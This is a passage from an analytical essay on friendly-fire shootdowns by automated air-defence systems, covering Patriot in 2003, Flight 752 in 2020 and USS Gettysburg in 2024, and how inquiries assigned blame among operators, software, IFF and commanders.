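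Hawley, who led the Army's study of the human side of these accidents, writes instead that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* describes how this can happen when Patriot radars close to one another track the same aircraft. The same interference may therefore have produced the second battery's report, in which case the report did very little to confirm the track.

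After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

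Hawley's version and Central Command's differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If the director ordered a launch, the mistake was believing the track, but if Hawley is right, the director consented to fire without knowing it. Hawley's version explains more, including why an aircraft and a ballistic missile could look alike to three crews, which the official summary does not address. But he did not say how the director's intention became known.

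### What the two inquiries found

The British Board investigated only the Tornado shootdown, while the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Neither sorted its findings into the categories used here.

| | British Board of Inquiry (2004) | Defense Science Board (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's IFF could fail without warning the crew. | Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Air-defence systems could not reliably share and match their tracks. Patriot's software and displays suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. |
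| Training | The crew were fully trained, but on generic threats. They had not concentrated on Iraqi weapons or on spotting false alarms. | Operators had learned to trust the software. |
| Doctrine and orders | Patriot crews were to engage early, under rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The battery worked in isolation and without Mode 1 codes. Planners routed aircraft without considering the batteries' positions. Aircrew had misleading instructions on flying without IFF. | The operating protocol was largely automatic. Batteries had weak links to other units, in some cases even to their own battalion. Aircraft needed protected corridors for their return. |
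| Individual error | None. The Patriot crew followed the rules, and the navigator had not switched off the IFF. | None identified. |

The British Board recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF failed and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should pass an IFF check after take-off and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. The US Defense Science Board wanted the Mode 4 faults fixed and operators given more control over a battery's actions. It was "puzzled" that no one had permanently fixed Mode 4's poor performance, which many training exercises had already revealed.

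The American military's public account of the Tornado shootdown was much narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. This was true, but five of the eight contributory factors in the British list concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, also mentioned the transponder in Parliament, but said that no single cause was to blame.

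### Why most alarms can be false

Over 30 days, the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even accurate software will produce many false alarms.

Apart from those two totals, the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that one friendly flight in ten produces an ambiguous track, one that briefly resembles a missile. That makes 4,100 ambiguous tracks. Suppose the software wrongly labels only 1 percent of them as missiles, and correctly labels all nine real missiles. The crews will see 50 missile labels, 41 of them on friendly aircraft. The chance that a label is right is:

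9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 0.18, or 18 percent.

The software handles 99 percent of the ambiguous friendly tracks correctly, but its missile reports are wrong 82 percent of the time. If Iraq had instead fired 900 missiles, also an invented number, 900 of the software's 941 missile reports would have been correct, or about 96 percent. It would have been sensible for a crew to trust every label with 900 missiles fired, but reckless in the original example.

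IFF should remove most of the false labels. If it worked on 95 percent of the mislabelled aircraft, again an invented figure, about two of the 11 remaining labels would be false. But a crew must avoid counting the same evidence twice. Patriot had already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify the Tornado as a missile, so the crew learned little new when they challenged it and got no reply.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during 41,000 sorties, so the error rate per flight was tiny. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of opportunities for a mistake. The record looked much worse to the operators, because two of the 11 targets that Patriot fired at were friendly.

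A commander might shoot even when a label is probably wrong, accepting some risk to aircraft in order to stop another Scud like the one that killed 28 people at Dhahran. That argument is strongest for ballistic missiles and weaker for the Tornado, because the nine missiles were all ballistic and the Defense Science Board mentioned no Iraqi anti-radiation missile. A commander has more reason to doubt an alarm about a weapon that the enemy seldom or never uses, which is one reason the British Board wanted criteria based on the known threat from Iraq.

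### Crews trained to trust the machine

Hawley thinks the Army should have expected these accidents. He traces the algorithms of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else would have been flying and hesitating would have had enormous consequences. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The mode came into use in 1991 against Scuds. The Army was proud of the results, and Hawley says this led it to rely on automatic mode without enough caution. It did so despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war.

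In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and urged the Army to be careful, but it instead shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The Army's own board of inquiry later criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley argues that a crew trained this way is as brittle as the software, because neither can handle situations it was not prepared for. The law already required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience this often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

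Hawley's account fits the Tornado shootdown well. The crew could have refused to fire and had about a minute to decide, but they had not been trained in when to doubt the display. Experiments have also studied this kind of automation bias. However, Hawley is describing his own rejected advice, and he does so knowing the outcome. The Army's operational tests are better evidence. According to *Machine Failing*, they had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected this nor told operators about it.

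*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have made a large difference, since they would have had just as little time and information. It mostly blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the military fixes its requirements at the start and soldiers test the product only when it is too late to change much. The British findings suggest that the article underrates training. A more sceptical crew could have used the minute to wait, which would probably have been enough. The article is more persuasive about the F/A-18, because no amount of practice would have let operators see that two radars were together producing a false missile track.

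*Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army Research Laboratory team led by Hawley urged the Army to redesign the automation so that operators kept effective control, and to reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needed.

### Discipline and redesign

Nobody faced charges or discipline for shooting down the Tornado, and Central Command found no negligence. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The director, who had not meant to fire, might have been startled enough by the launch to reconsider, but anyone who still believed a ballistic missile was coming had every reason to let the interceptor continue.

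It is unclear whether the director received the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. A news story on the same summary, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, which would be the clearest case of individual error in either shooting. The summary gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who broke which procedure, or whether following it would have saved White.

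White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, in 2007, according to a Reuters story listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*. American courts protect military contractors from liability for combat losses. That protection had defeated the families of Flight 655, and she faced it too.

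The quickest and crudest reform came after a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was not tested during the war. It was still in force in 2017.

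The Army later modified Patriot's software and displays, added checks before a launch, and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley credits the Army with these changes but reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that operators still moved on before mastering the job. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed three airmen in 2003.

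The two shootings do not look like a responsibility gap. People chose the broad criteria, accepted unreliable IFF and left a known fault out of the training course, and they had years to decide otherwise. The inquiries described those decisions without naming anyone who made them. The only person an inquiry is known to have recommended for a reprimand was the tactical director, who was the last to face the problem and had the least time to solve it.

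## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

At 6.12 on the morning of 8 January 2020, a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv as Flight 752. Less than three minutes later, an Iranian air-defence crew fired a missile at it, then another 30 seconds after that. The aircraft crashed at 6.18, killing all 176 people aboard. Most of the dead were Iranians, as they had been on Flight 655, but this time Iran had fired the missiles. Iran blamed the man who fired, whereas the inquiries into the Patriot shootings had mostly blamed procedures and equipment.

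About four hours before the flight took off, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack and had moved mobile missile units around the capital. The unit that shot down Flight 752 belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that defends Iran's system of government. For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and dismissed talk of a missile as "psychological warfare", before admitting that Iran had shot down the plane and calling it human error.

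The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) sets out the sequence of errors, and a final report in March 2021 revised some of the figures. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), published three months later, is a separate analysis by a team of officials who had classified intelligence but no access to the missile unit's crew or recorders. Almost everything known about what happened inside the unit therefore comes from Iran, whereas Fogarty had the Vincennes's tapes.

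### A heading wrong by 105 degrees

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own search radar, tracking radar and short-range missiles. Its radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. The system can convert that into a correct compass direction only if it is aligned with north, and the crew must make sure that it is. Iran's investigators concluded that the crew had not aligned it correctly after moving the vehicle 100 metres at 4.54 that morning. From then on, the display added 105 degrees to every direction.

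| | In reality | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Where the airliner was, seen from the vehicle | 143°, southeast | 248°, west-southwest |
| Where the airliner was heading | 309°, northwest | 54°, northeast |
| Distance, speed and height | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The true directions are from the 2020 report, which put the error at 107 degrees. The right-hand column uses the final report's figure of 105 degrees, and the two-degree difference has no practical effect.

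The error rotated the whole picture around the vehicle. The display correctly showed Flight 752 flying towards the missile unit, but the aircraft appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq, where an American attack might well have come from, instead of from the airport. If the operator had orders to watch a particular sector, he would probably have thought he was facing Iraq.

A wrong heading could not make a climbing airliner look like a cruise missile in level flight. Missile experts told the Government of Canada's team that the heading error should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or vertical movement. The team could not establish how precisely this vehicle showed altitude, and Iran has not explained how the operator classified the target. He may have misread the climb, ignored it or never had a clear indication of it.

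### Forty-three seconds

The operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56. By Iran's account, he tried to report it 23 seconds later to a Coordination Center, whose staff were supposed to help him identify targets and to give or refuse permission to fire. The center's recordings contain no such message. He waited another 20 seconds, heard nothing and fired at 6:14:39.

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the recorded times, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, and the investigators allowed for an error of only about three seconds in such times. Even 43 seconds was less than the minute or so the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado.

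The first missile exploded near the airliner 17 seconds after launch. The operator's radar kept tracking the aircraft, and he fired again 13 seconds after the explosion. By then he had some evidence against his first judgement, because the aircraft had kept flying after being hit, but a crew expecting cruise missiles could easily conclude that the first shot had missed. Experts consulted by the Canadian team thought he could probably have stopped the second missile in flight by cutting its radar guidance.

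According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order to fire was not authorised to fire. Its investigators counted this rule as a layer of protection against mistakes. In Baum and Laux's terms the rule was a gate, but nothing enforced it, because the vehicle launched its missiles without any signal from the centre.

There is a military reason to build a launcher that can fire without a signal from headquarters. Attackers usually target air defences first, and they could disarm a launcher that needed the signal by cutting the link. But this design relies on the operator's obedience and training to prevent an unauthorised launch. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that this operator may have trained others on the Tor-M1. If so, he almost certainly knew the rule, and Iran should have been worried about what he was teaching.

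The missile operator may not have tried to call at all. Hajizadeh suggested the network was overloaded or jammed. Tehran's military prosecutor, Gholam Abbas Torki, found no solid evidence of jamming, and the Canadian team thought overload more likely if there was an outage. But an overload should have affected other missile units too, and Iran has not said whether it did.

### What the Tor-M1 left to its operator

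The Tor-M1 automatically searched for targets, tracked them and guided the missile. Its computer displayed a radar contact as a target if the contact met set criteria, including movement towards the launch vehicle. After launch, the vehicle steered the missile by radio, and a fuse detonated the warhead close to the aircraft. The operator had to decide what the target was, seek permission and fire. The Tor-M1 was a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, and a person selected Flight 752 as the target.

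It is harder to say how much the Tor-M1 helped its operator identify the aircraft. The Government of Canada's team wrote that a Tor-M1 in good condition, properly used, should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. Elsewhere the team wrote that the system cannot easily make that distinction by itself. Both statements can be true if the operator has to make the distinction from speed, height and climb. That is a lot to expect in 43 seconds from someone who believes the country is about to be attacked.

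IFF might not have helped the crew identify Flight 752. The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic control received its replies. But some Russian interrogators transmit in a different radio band from the one civil transponders use, so the vehicle might have been unable to interrogate an airliner's transponder even with its IFF switched on. The Canadian team could not find out whether this vehicle had IFF. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although the glow near the horizon could have hidden them.

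The vehicle needs a crew of three or four, including a commander, but Iran's final report covered only the operator's actions. Apart from the operator, probably only a crew member sitting beside him could have overridden the shot in time, and Iran has not said what the rest of the crew saw or did.

### The airport beside the missiles

The Guards had placed launchers, on the highest alert, in the path of aircraft using an international airport. Iran's military rated the danger of mistaking an airliner for an enemy as "very high" along the Iraqi border, "high" on four air routes in the west and "low" for departures from Tehran. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 5.15, about three hours after the missile attack on Iraq, but they left Tehran open and did not warn airlines.

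The Canadian team considered the "low" rating severely flawed, and that criticism seems right. Iran argued that it had to clear the western routes because an American attack would leave no time to redirect aircraft, but aircraft climbing out of Tehran over missile crews would have been no easier to redirect. Iran's military later repeated its assessment, taking the operator's errors into account, and again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly. Since 176 deaths did not change the result, the assessment was not measuring the danger to passengers.

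Who kept the airspace open is less clear. The Government of Canada's team thought military and civilian officials probably shared the decision, and that the Supreme Council for National Security very likely had final authority over it. The military alone made all the other dangerous choices on the team's list, such as where to position the launchers.

Iran took one precaution at Tehran. From about 4.00, airliners needed military approval to start their engines. Flight 752's request went to a military coordination centre at 5.54 and was approved a minute later. That centre also had civil radar data. So part of the Iranian military knew that an airliner was about to leave before another part mistook it for a missile. The approvals could protect airliners only if the missile crews were told about them, and nobody outside Iran knows whether the information reached the launcher or the officers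 directly above it.

US regulators barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 3.40, but Ukraine was not on their distribution list. Iran's final report nevertheless criticised the Ukrainian airline for not following events on social media. Crowe had similarly complained in 1988 that Flight 655 ignored the distress frequency. Iran had more reason than most countries to know better, since the international guidance on protecting airliners from military activity was developed in response to the loss of Flight 655.

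### Did the command miss earlier warnings?

Nine airliners left the airport before Flight 752 that night, four of them after the launcher was moved at 4.54. If the launcher was operating with a false heading, those four should also have appeared to come from Iraq. The Canadian team reasoned that the operator would have asked his superiors about them, and that the superiors should have noticed that his directions disagreed with theirs. The team concluded that the command very likely missed several chances to correct the error or remove the operator.

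FlightGlobal reported that, according to Iranian investigators, the unit was on standby until 6.07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If standby meant that the radar was off, no one could have seen the earlier flights in the wrong place. The Canadian team found it implausible that a launcher would sit idle for over an hour during the highest state of alert. They also doubted that such a short move would have upset the alignment, since a crew would normally drive the vehicle that far without shutting it down.

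These are good objections, but the Canadian alternative also lacks direct evidence. It is inferred from what a crew following Iran's stated procedures would have done, and the team produced no record of any earlier call. If the operator did see four airliners apparently coming from Iraq, he didn't fire at them, probably because the centre answered and told him what they were. In that case, the check worked while the communication line was working, and officers who relied on it had even more reason to provide a second line.

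### An inquiry that stopped at the operator

The final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021), gave the formal cause as the launch of two missiles and the explosion of the first near the aircraft. The bilingual report ran to 285 pages, according to IranWire, and AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021) counted two paragraphs on causes. The investigators held that military activities fell outside an inquiry under international civil aviation rules.

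The Transportation Safety Board of Canada rejected that reading in its *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021). It objected that Iran had not discussed how commanders supervised crews in the field, or what the Guards had since done to prevent it from happening again. Ukraine called Iran's report "a cynical attempt to hide" the true causes, and ministers quoted in the Government of Canada's *Canada confirms receipt of Iran’s accident investigation final report* (2021) complained that it had "no hard facts or evidence".

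Iran's own investigators made the best case for a wider inquiry. In 2020 they wrote that removing the people at fault would not prevent another accident, because the factors that had led those people into error would remain and could lead others into it. But they left the military factors for the military to examine.

Canada lost 55 citizens, and its politicians drew stronger conclusions than its experts. Yaworski, who led the forensic team, presented a factual analysis without legal conclusions. The team found no evidence of premeditation and thought the operator had probably made a genuine mistake. In a statement, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau treated the analysis as confirming that Iran had violated international law. He also accused senior officials of hiding behind "low-ranking scapegoats", an accusation close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Iran called the charge of scapegoating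 "baseless and unacceptable", according to Iran Times (2021).

### The sentences

In April 2023 a military court in Tehran convicted ten members of the armed forces, whom the judiciary did not name. The commander of the Tor-M1 received terms of ten and three years for firing without permission and against orders. Many news reports added these up to 13 years. The other nine received between one and three years.

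The association of victims' families rejected the proceedings as a sham that shielded senior commanders. Many relatives also doubt that the shooting was a mistake, and some believe that Iran kept airliners flying to deter an American attack. The Canadian team's findings do not support a planned shooting, but the families' complaint about senior commanders does not depend on one. Hajizadeh had admitted that his units' "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire", and he had never stood trial when an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

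### Claims between states

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which all lost citizens or residents, have brought cases against Iran under two treaties. In July 2023 they sued at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. They accused Iran of failing to prevent the shootdown and failing to investigate and prosecute it fairly. In January 2024 they filed a complaint with the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization under the Chicago Convention, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

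Iran argued that the council had no jurisdiction. The council rejected that objection in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month. The court then had two cases about Flight 752. More than five years after the shootdown, neither the council nor the court had ruled on whether Iran was liable.

The Montreal Convention may be the harder of the two to apply. It covers people who destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", and an operator who meant to hit a cruise missile did not intend to destroy an airliner. Relying on that point would be awkward for Iran, however, because it invoked the same convention against the United States in 1989 over a shooting that the Americans also called a mistake.

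### Stress in one country, disobedience in the other

In 1988 American reviewers excused a crew who misread their instruments during a gun battle, but Iran imprisoned an operator who misread his while expecting an attack. Hajizadeh attributed the disaster to "the hasty decision of one person". The difference in treatment is partly fair, because Captain Rogers had his superior's permission to fire, whereas the Iranian operator, if his government's account is true, broke a rule that would have saved everyone on board. Asking for permission would also have been a better safeguard in Tehran than it was in 1988. Rear Admiral Less could not check what the Vincennes crew told him, but the Iranian military had approved Flight 752's departure and had the means to identify it.

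The finding of disobedience also suited the operator's superiors, because it attributed the deaths to the one step for which he alone was responsible. The American finding of stress suited the Navy because it attributed the error to circumstances for which nobody had to answer. No senior officer in either country is known to have been penalized for the arrangements that put an airliner within range of a frightened crew.

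## USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook US Navy F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew of two had ejected. The second narrowly missed another jet, and nobody died. Both jets came from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier the Gettysburg was there to protect. The Gettysburg belonged to the same class as the Vincennes and also carried Aegis.

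The Navy released its investigation a year later, in December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw it, and the report is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times. Much of the text is redacted, including most of what it says about discipline.

### A cruiser that had lost track of its own side

The Truman and its escorts sailed in September 2024 and later took over the fight against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships. The Gettysburg was the group's air-defence commander, so it had to tell friendly aircraft from threats for every ship. It had little practice doing this with the Truman. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' finding that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It rejoined on 18 December and took no part in planning the air strikes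 on Yemen that the Truman launched three days later.

Air Force Times reported that the strike aircraft took off at about 5 pm. Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to automatically share their positions and identities, failed about an hour later and stayed down until just after 9 pm. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and the carrier group switched more of its strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the switch surprised him and that he had called his superiors to object. The air wing's briefing on air defence had not reached every unit.

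As the jets returned, some messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Several were still in the air, and the two F/A-18s that the ship later fired at were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". A crew that believed all its aircraft had landed had an obvious reason to think anything approaching the carrier was hostile, especially after an evening of real missiles and drones.

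The Gettysburg's main radar was also partly off until shortly before the shooting because the crew had to reduce its coverage while the ship's helicopter landed. An E-2D, the aircraft that provides the group's airborne radar coverage, was having radar trouble too.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained in early 2025 how this could have misled the crew. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that an operator received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the radar coverage went down. When coverage returned, the ship detected the jet as a new contact, and someone identified it as an incoming missile. Eyer was writing before the investigation came out and did not name his informants, but his account would help explain the mistake. Sailors who had followed an aircraft for an hour would have known what it was, whereas a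 new contact close to the ship and approaching it looks like a cruise missile.

### Two launches in about a minute

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm Greenwich time, or nearly 2.30 am in Yemen. The first jet was a refuelling aircraft coming in to land. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. The missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. The pilot pulled the ejection handle without a word, and heard the missile explode just after his parachute opened.

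On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 11.25 that the display showed friendly symbols on an object the group had identified as a cruise missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

The second jet had recently refuelled from the first and was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile rising and turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and told his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 18 to 37 metres) behind them, shook the jet and hit the sea. The Washington Times (2025) says the missile deactivated before impact, which could mean the ship had aborted it. The crew's testimony describes only a miss, and no account identifies anyone who gave an order to abort.

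The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf, was the officer best placed to give an order to stop the engagement. Investigators found that he gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The wording would have mattered because, in American air-defence orders, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight carry on to their targets, while "hold fire" means stopping those as well if possible. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it, and it is unclear why.

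Eyer explains that a strike group works by "command by negation". The captain in charge of air defence acts on his own authority, and the admiral or his watch captain intervenes only to stop him. An operator supervising a Patriot battery in automatic mode has the same role as the admiral. This arrangement makes sense because a ship that had to ask permission might be hit while it waited. But the admiral's staff then have to notice a mistake, understand it and speak before the missile leaves. The admiral had about a minute to stop the second shot, and according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that he should have done so.

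### An automatic safeguard that needed a working IFF

Aegis should have prevented both launches by itself. Eyer writes that before any missile launch, the ship automatically challenges the target using Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF, and will not fire if it gets a valid reply. F/A-18s carry Mode 5 transponders. However, the safeguard can block a shot only if the reply reaches the part of the system that controls the missiles. Otherwise, the system cannot distinguish a friendly jet from an aircraft that never answered.

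On the Gettysburg, replies did get lost. The investigators recorded several intermittent faults, including out-of-date IFF data on the screens and a failure to display Mode 5 at all. IFF also failed to match with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, or CEC, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture. Eyer goes further and says the Aegis software was delaying three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, the positions that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. The published findings support him on the first two. He also says that CEC was not working that night and that the ship had not reported it.

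A hypothetical example shows how much such faults should change a crew's judgement. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that a missile never answers IFF. If IFF works 99 percent of the time on friendly jets, the chance that a silent object is a missile is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. If it works only half the time, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 67 percent. With a possible missile seconds away, a captain could reasonably fire at 99 percent, but at 67 percent one shot in three would be at a friendly jet.

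TWZ reports that the people on watch were unaware that IFF was not working, although several of them told investigators that it had failed often. The investigation attributed part of the error to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning properly. An intermittent fault encourages that belief because the equipment may work when someone checks it. The watch team needed a warning that IFF had become unreliable, as the Tornado's crew had in 2003.

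Ten months earlier, faulty equipment had prevented a friendly-fire loss. A German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, but the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider's report on the Gettysburg.

### Who knew about the defects

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that let the Gettysburg work with other units, which affected identification and weapons coordination, among other things. Link 16 had been getting noticeably worse for weeks. According to Air Force Times, the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Some of the information never made it up the chain of command because people failed to report the faults properly.

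A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Both officials praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly but did not say who had accepted it with those defects.

Eyer blames the Naval Sea Systems Command, which supplies ships with their computer systems. He says it delivered a rushed version of the software with serious faults, did not tell the crew about them, and had known since 2021 about the one affecting reports of radar emissions. He concedes that every version has faults and that trivial ones can normally wait for the next update. But a crew can work around a fault only if it knows about it. If he is right, whoever decided not to tell the crew deserves a large share of the blame.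 No one from the command or the contractors is known to have been held accountable.

### The Navy's verdict

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes in its summary: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for the duty to speak up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, and to insist until someone listens. The summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis, which are all prominent in the report itself.

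The training complaint is well supported. An official of the strike group told investigators that its ships had practised together for only two days before moving on, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The investigators also thought fatigue might have contributed. They still concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

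The investigators criticized Hodges most harshly. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", a phrase quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and by several other outlets. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. They accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited him, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. But they also held that he could have understood the condition of his equipment and crew and done something about both.

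That last judgement is fair with respect to the symptoms. Hodges could have treated a missing reply on an unreliable IFF system with suspicion, and ordered his crew to confirm identifications by voice, without knowing which line of software was at fault. The judgement is less fair if the Navy withheld the faults from him, because he could not then have known that an automatic safeguard might fail.

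Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed off on the report, writing "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group. No reviewer of the Vincennes report made a comparable admission. There is no record of whether Wikoff's admission had any consequences for him.

There is little record of discipline, and the report does not name Hodges. He left the ship in January 2025, about a month after the shooting. Air Force Times and TWZ both say that the Navy relieved him, but naval officers also use "relieved" for an ordinary handover. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer wrote that Hodges was not dismissed but that his career was over.

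A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved. These could range from removing someone's qualification to stand watch to procedures under military law, he said in remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. He added that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Investigators found that some airmen's accounts of the shooting had already spread on social media after the aircrew became upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or answering for it.

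When Carlucci announced in 1988 that he would punish no one, the public could judge that decision against a published report. In 2025 the Navy announced that it had held people to account but did not publish their names or penalties. Other crews may still become more careful if they hear about the penalties, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Navy penalised the officers who sent out a badly prepared ship or only the sailors who were on watch.

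### Thirty-six years after Flight 655

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A* notes that the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air-defence equipment. It also had an easier identification problem than the Vincennes, because the aircraft were friendly and carried encrypted transponders designed to identify them as such.

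The Vincennes's consoles showed the airliner correctly and the crew misread or ignored them, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment seems not to have shown the most important information. Better displays of the kind Crowe and Fogarty wanted after 1988 would not have helped, because an arrow showing that an aircraft was descending would have made a jet coming in to land look more like an attacker. People elsewhere in the group had identified the jet correctly, as USS Sides had identified the airliner in 1988, but the identification again failed to reach the captain in a form that changed his mind.

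Time was short in both cases, but the reviewers treated it differently. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his superiors accepted this as an excuse. The time Hodges had before the first launch is not public. His investigators said that people had enough time, and their case is strongest for the second missile, because by then the airmen, the lawyer and the staff had new reasons to object from the first.

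People spoke up in both incidents. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed this up. In 2024, according to Eyer, a woman on the Truman announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was neither persistent nor forceful enough to be heard. An operator on the Gettysburg had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

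The Navy has asked for more forceful backup, and a louder warning might well have saved the first jet. But on the Vincennes, the most forceful man was the one shouting that the airliner was descending, and he was wrong. A captain who gives way to whoever insists most will sometimes be persuaded of a false threat. Both crews would have gained more from routinely checking any report that contradicted what they believed or was about to lead to a launch, however quietly someone made it.

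The two cases differ most in how the captains were judged. Crowe and Crist judged Rogers mainly by what his crew had told him. Hodges's investigators judged his decision against all the information available to him, whether or not he had used it. Rogers would probably have failed that test too, since consoles a few feet from his chair showed the airliner climbing. Hodges could have defended himself under the 1988 standard by arguing that his team gave him a false picture during an attack, which is close to what the investigators found.

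Some of the difference is deserved. The Gettysburg was responsible for keeping track of the group's own jets, and its crew could have asked the carrier by radio whether any were still flying. The Vincennes had no comparable way to ask about an Iranian airliner. But the Navy also had less to lose by criticising Hodges. A finding against Rogers would have helped Iran's case and the families' lawsuits, while the Gettysburg's victims were American servicemen who survived, and no foreign government was waiting to use the report.

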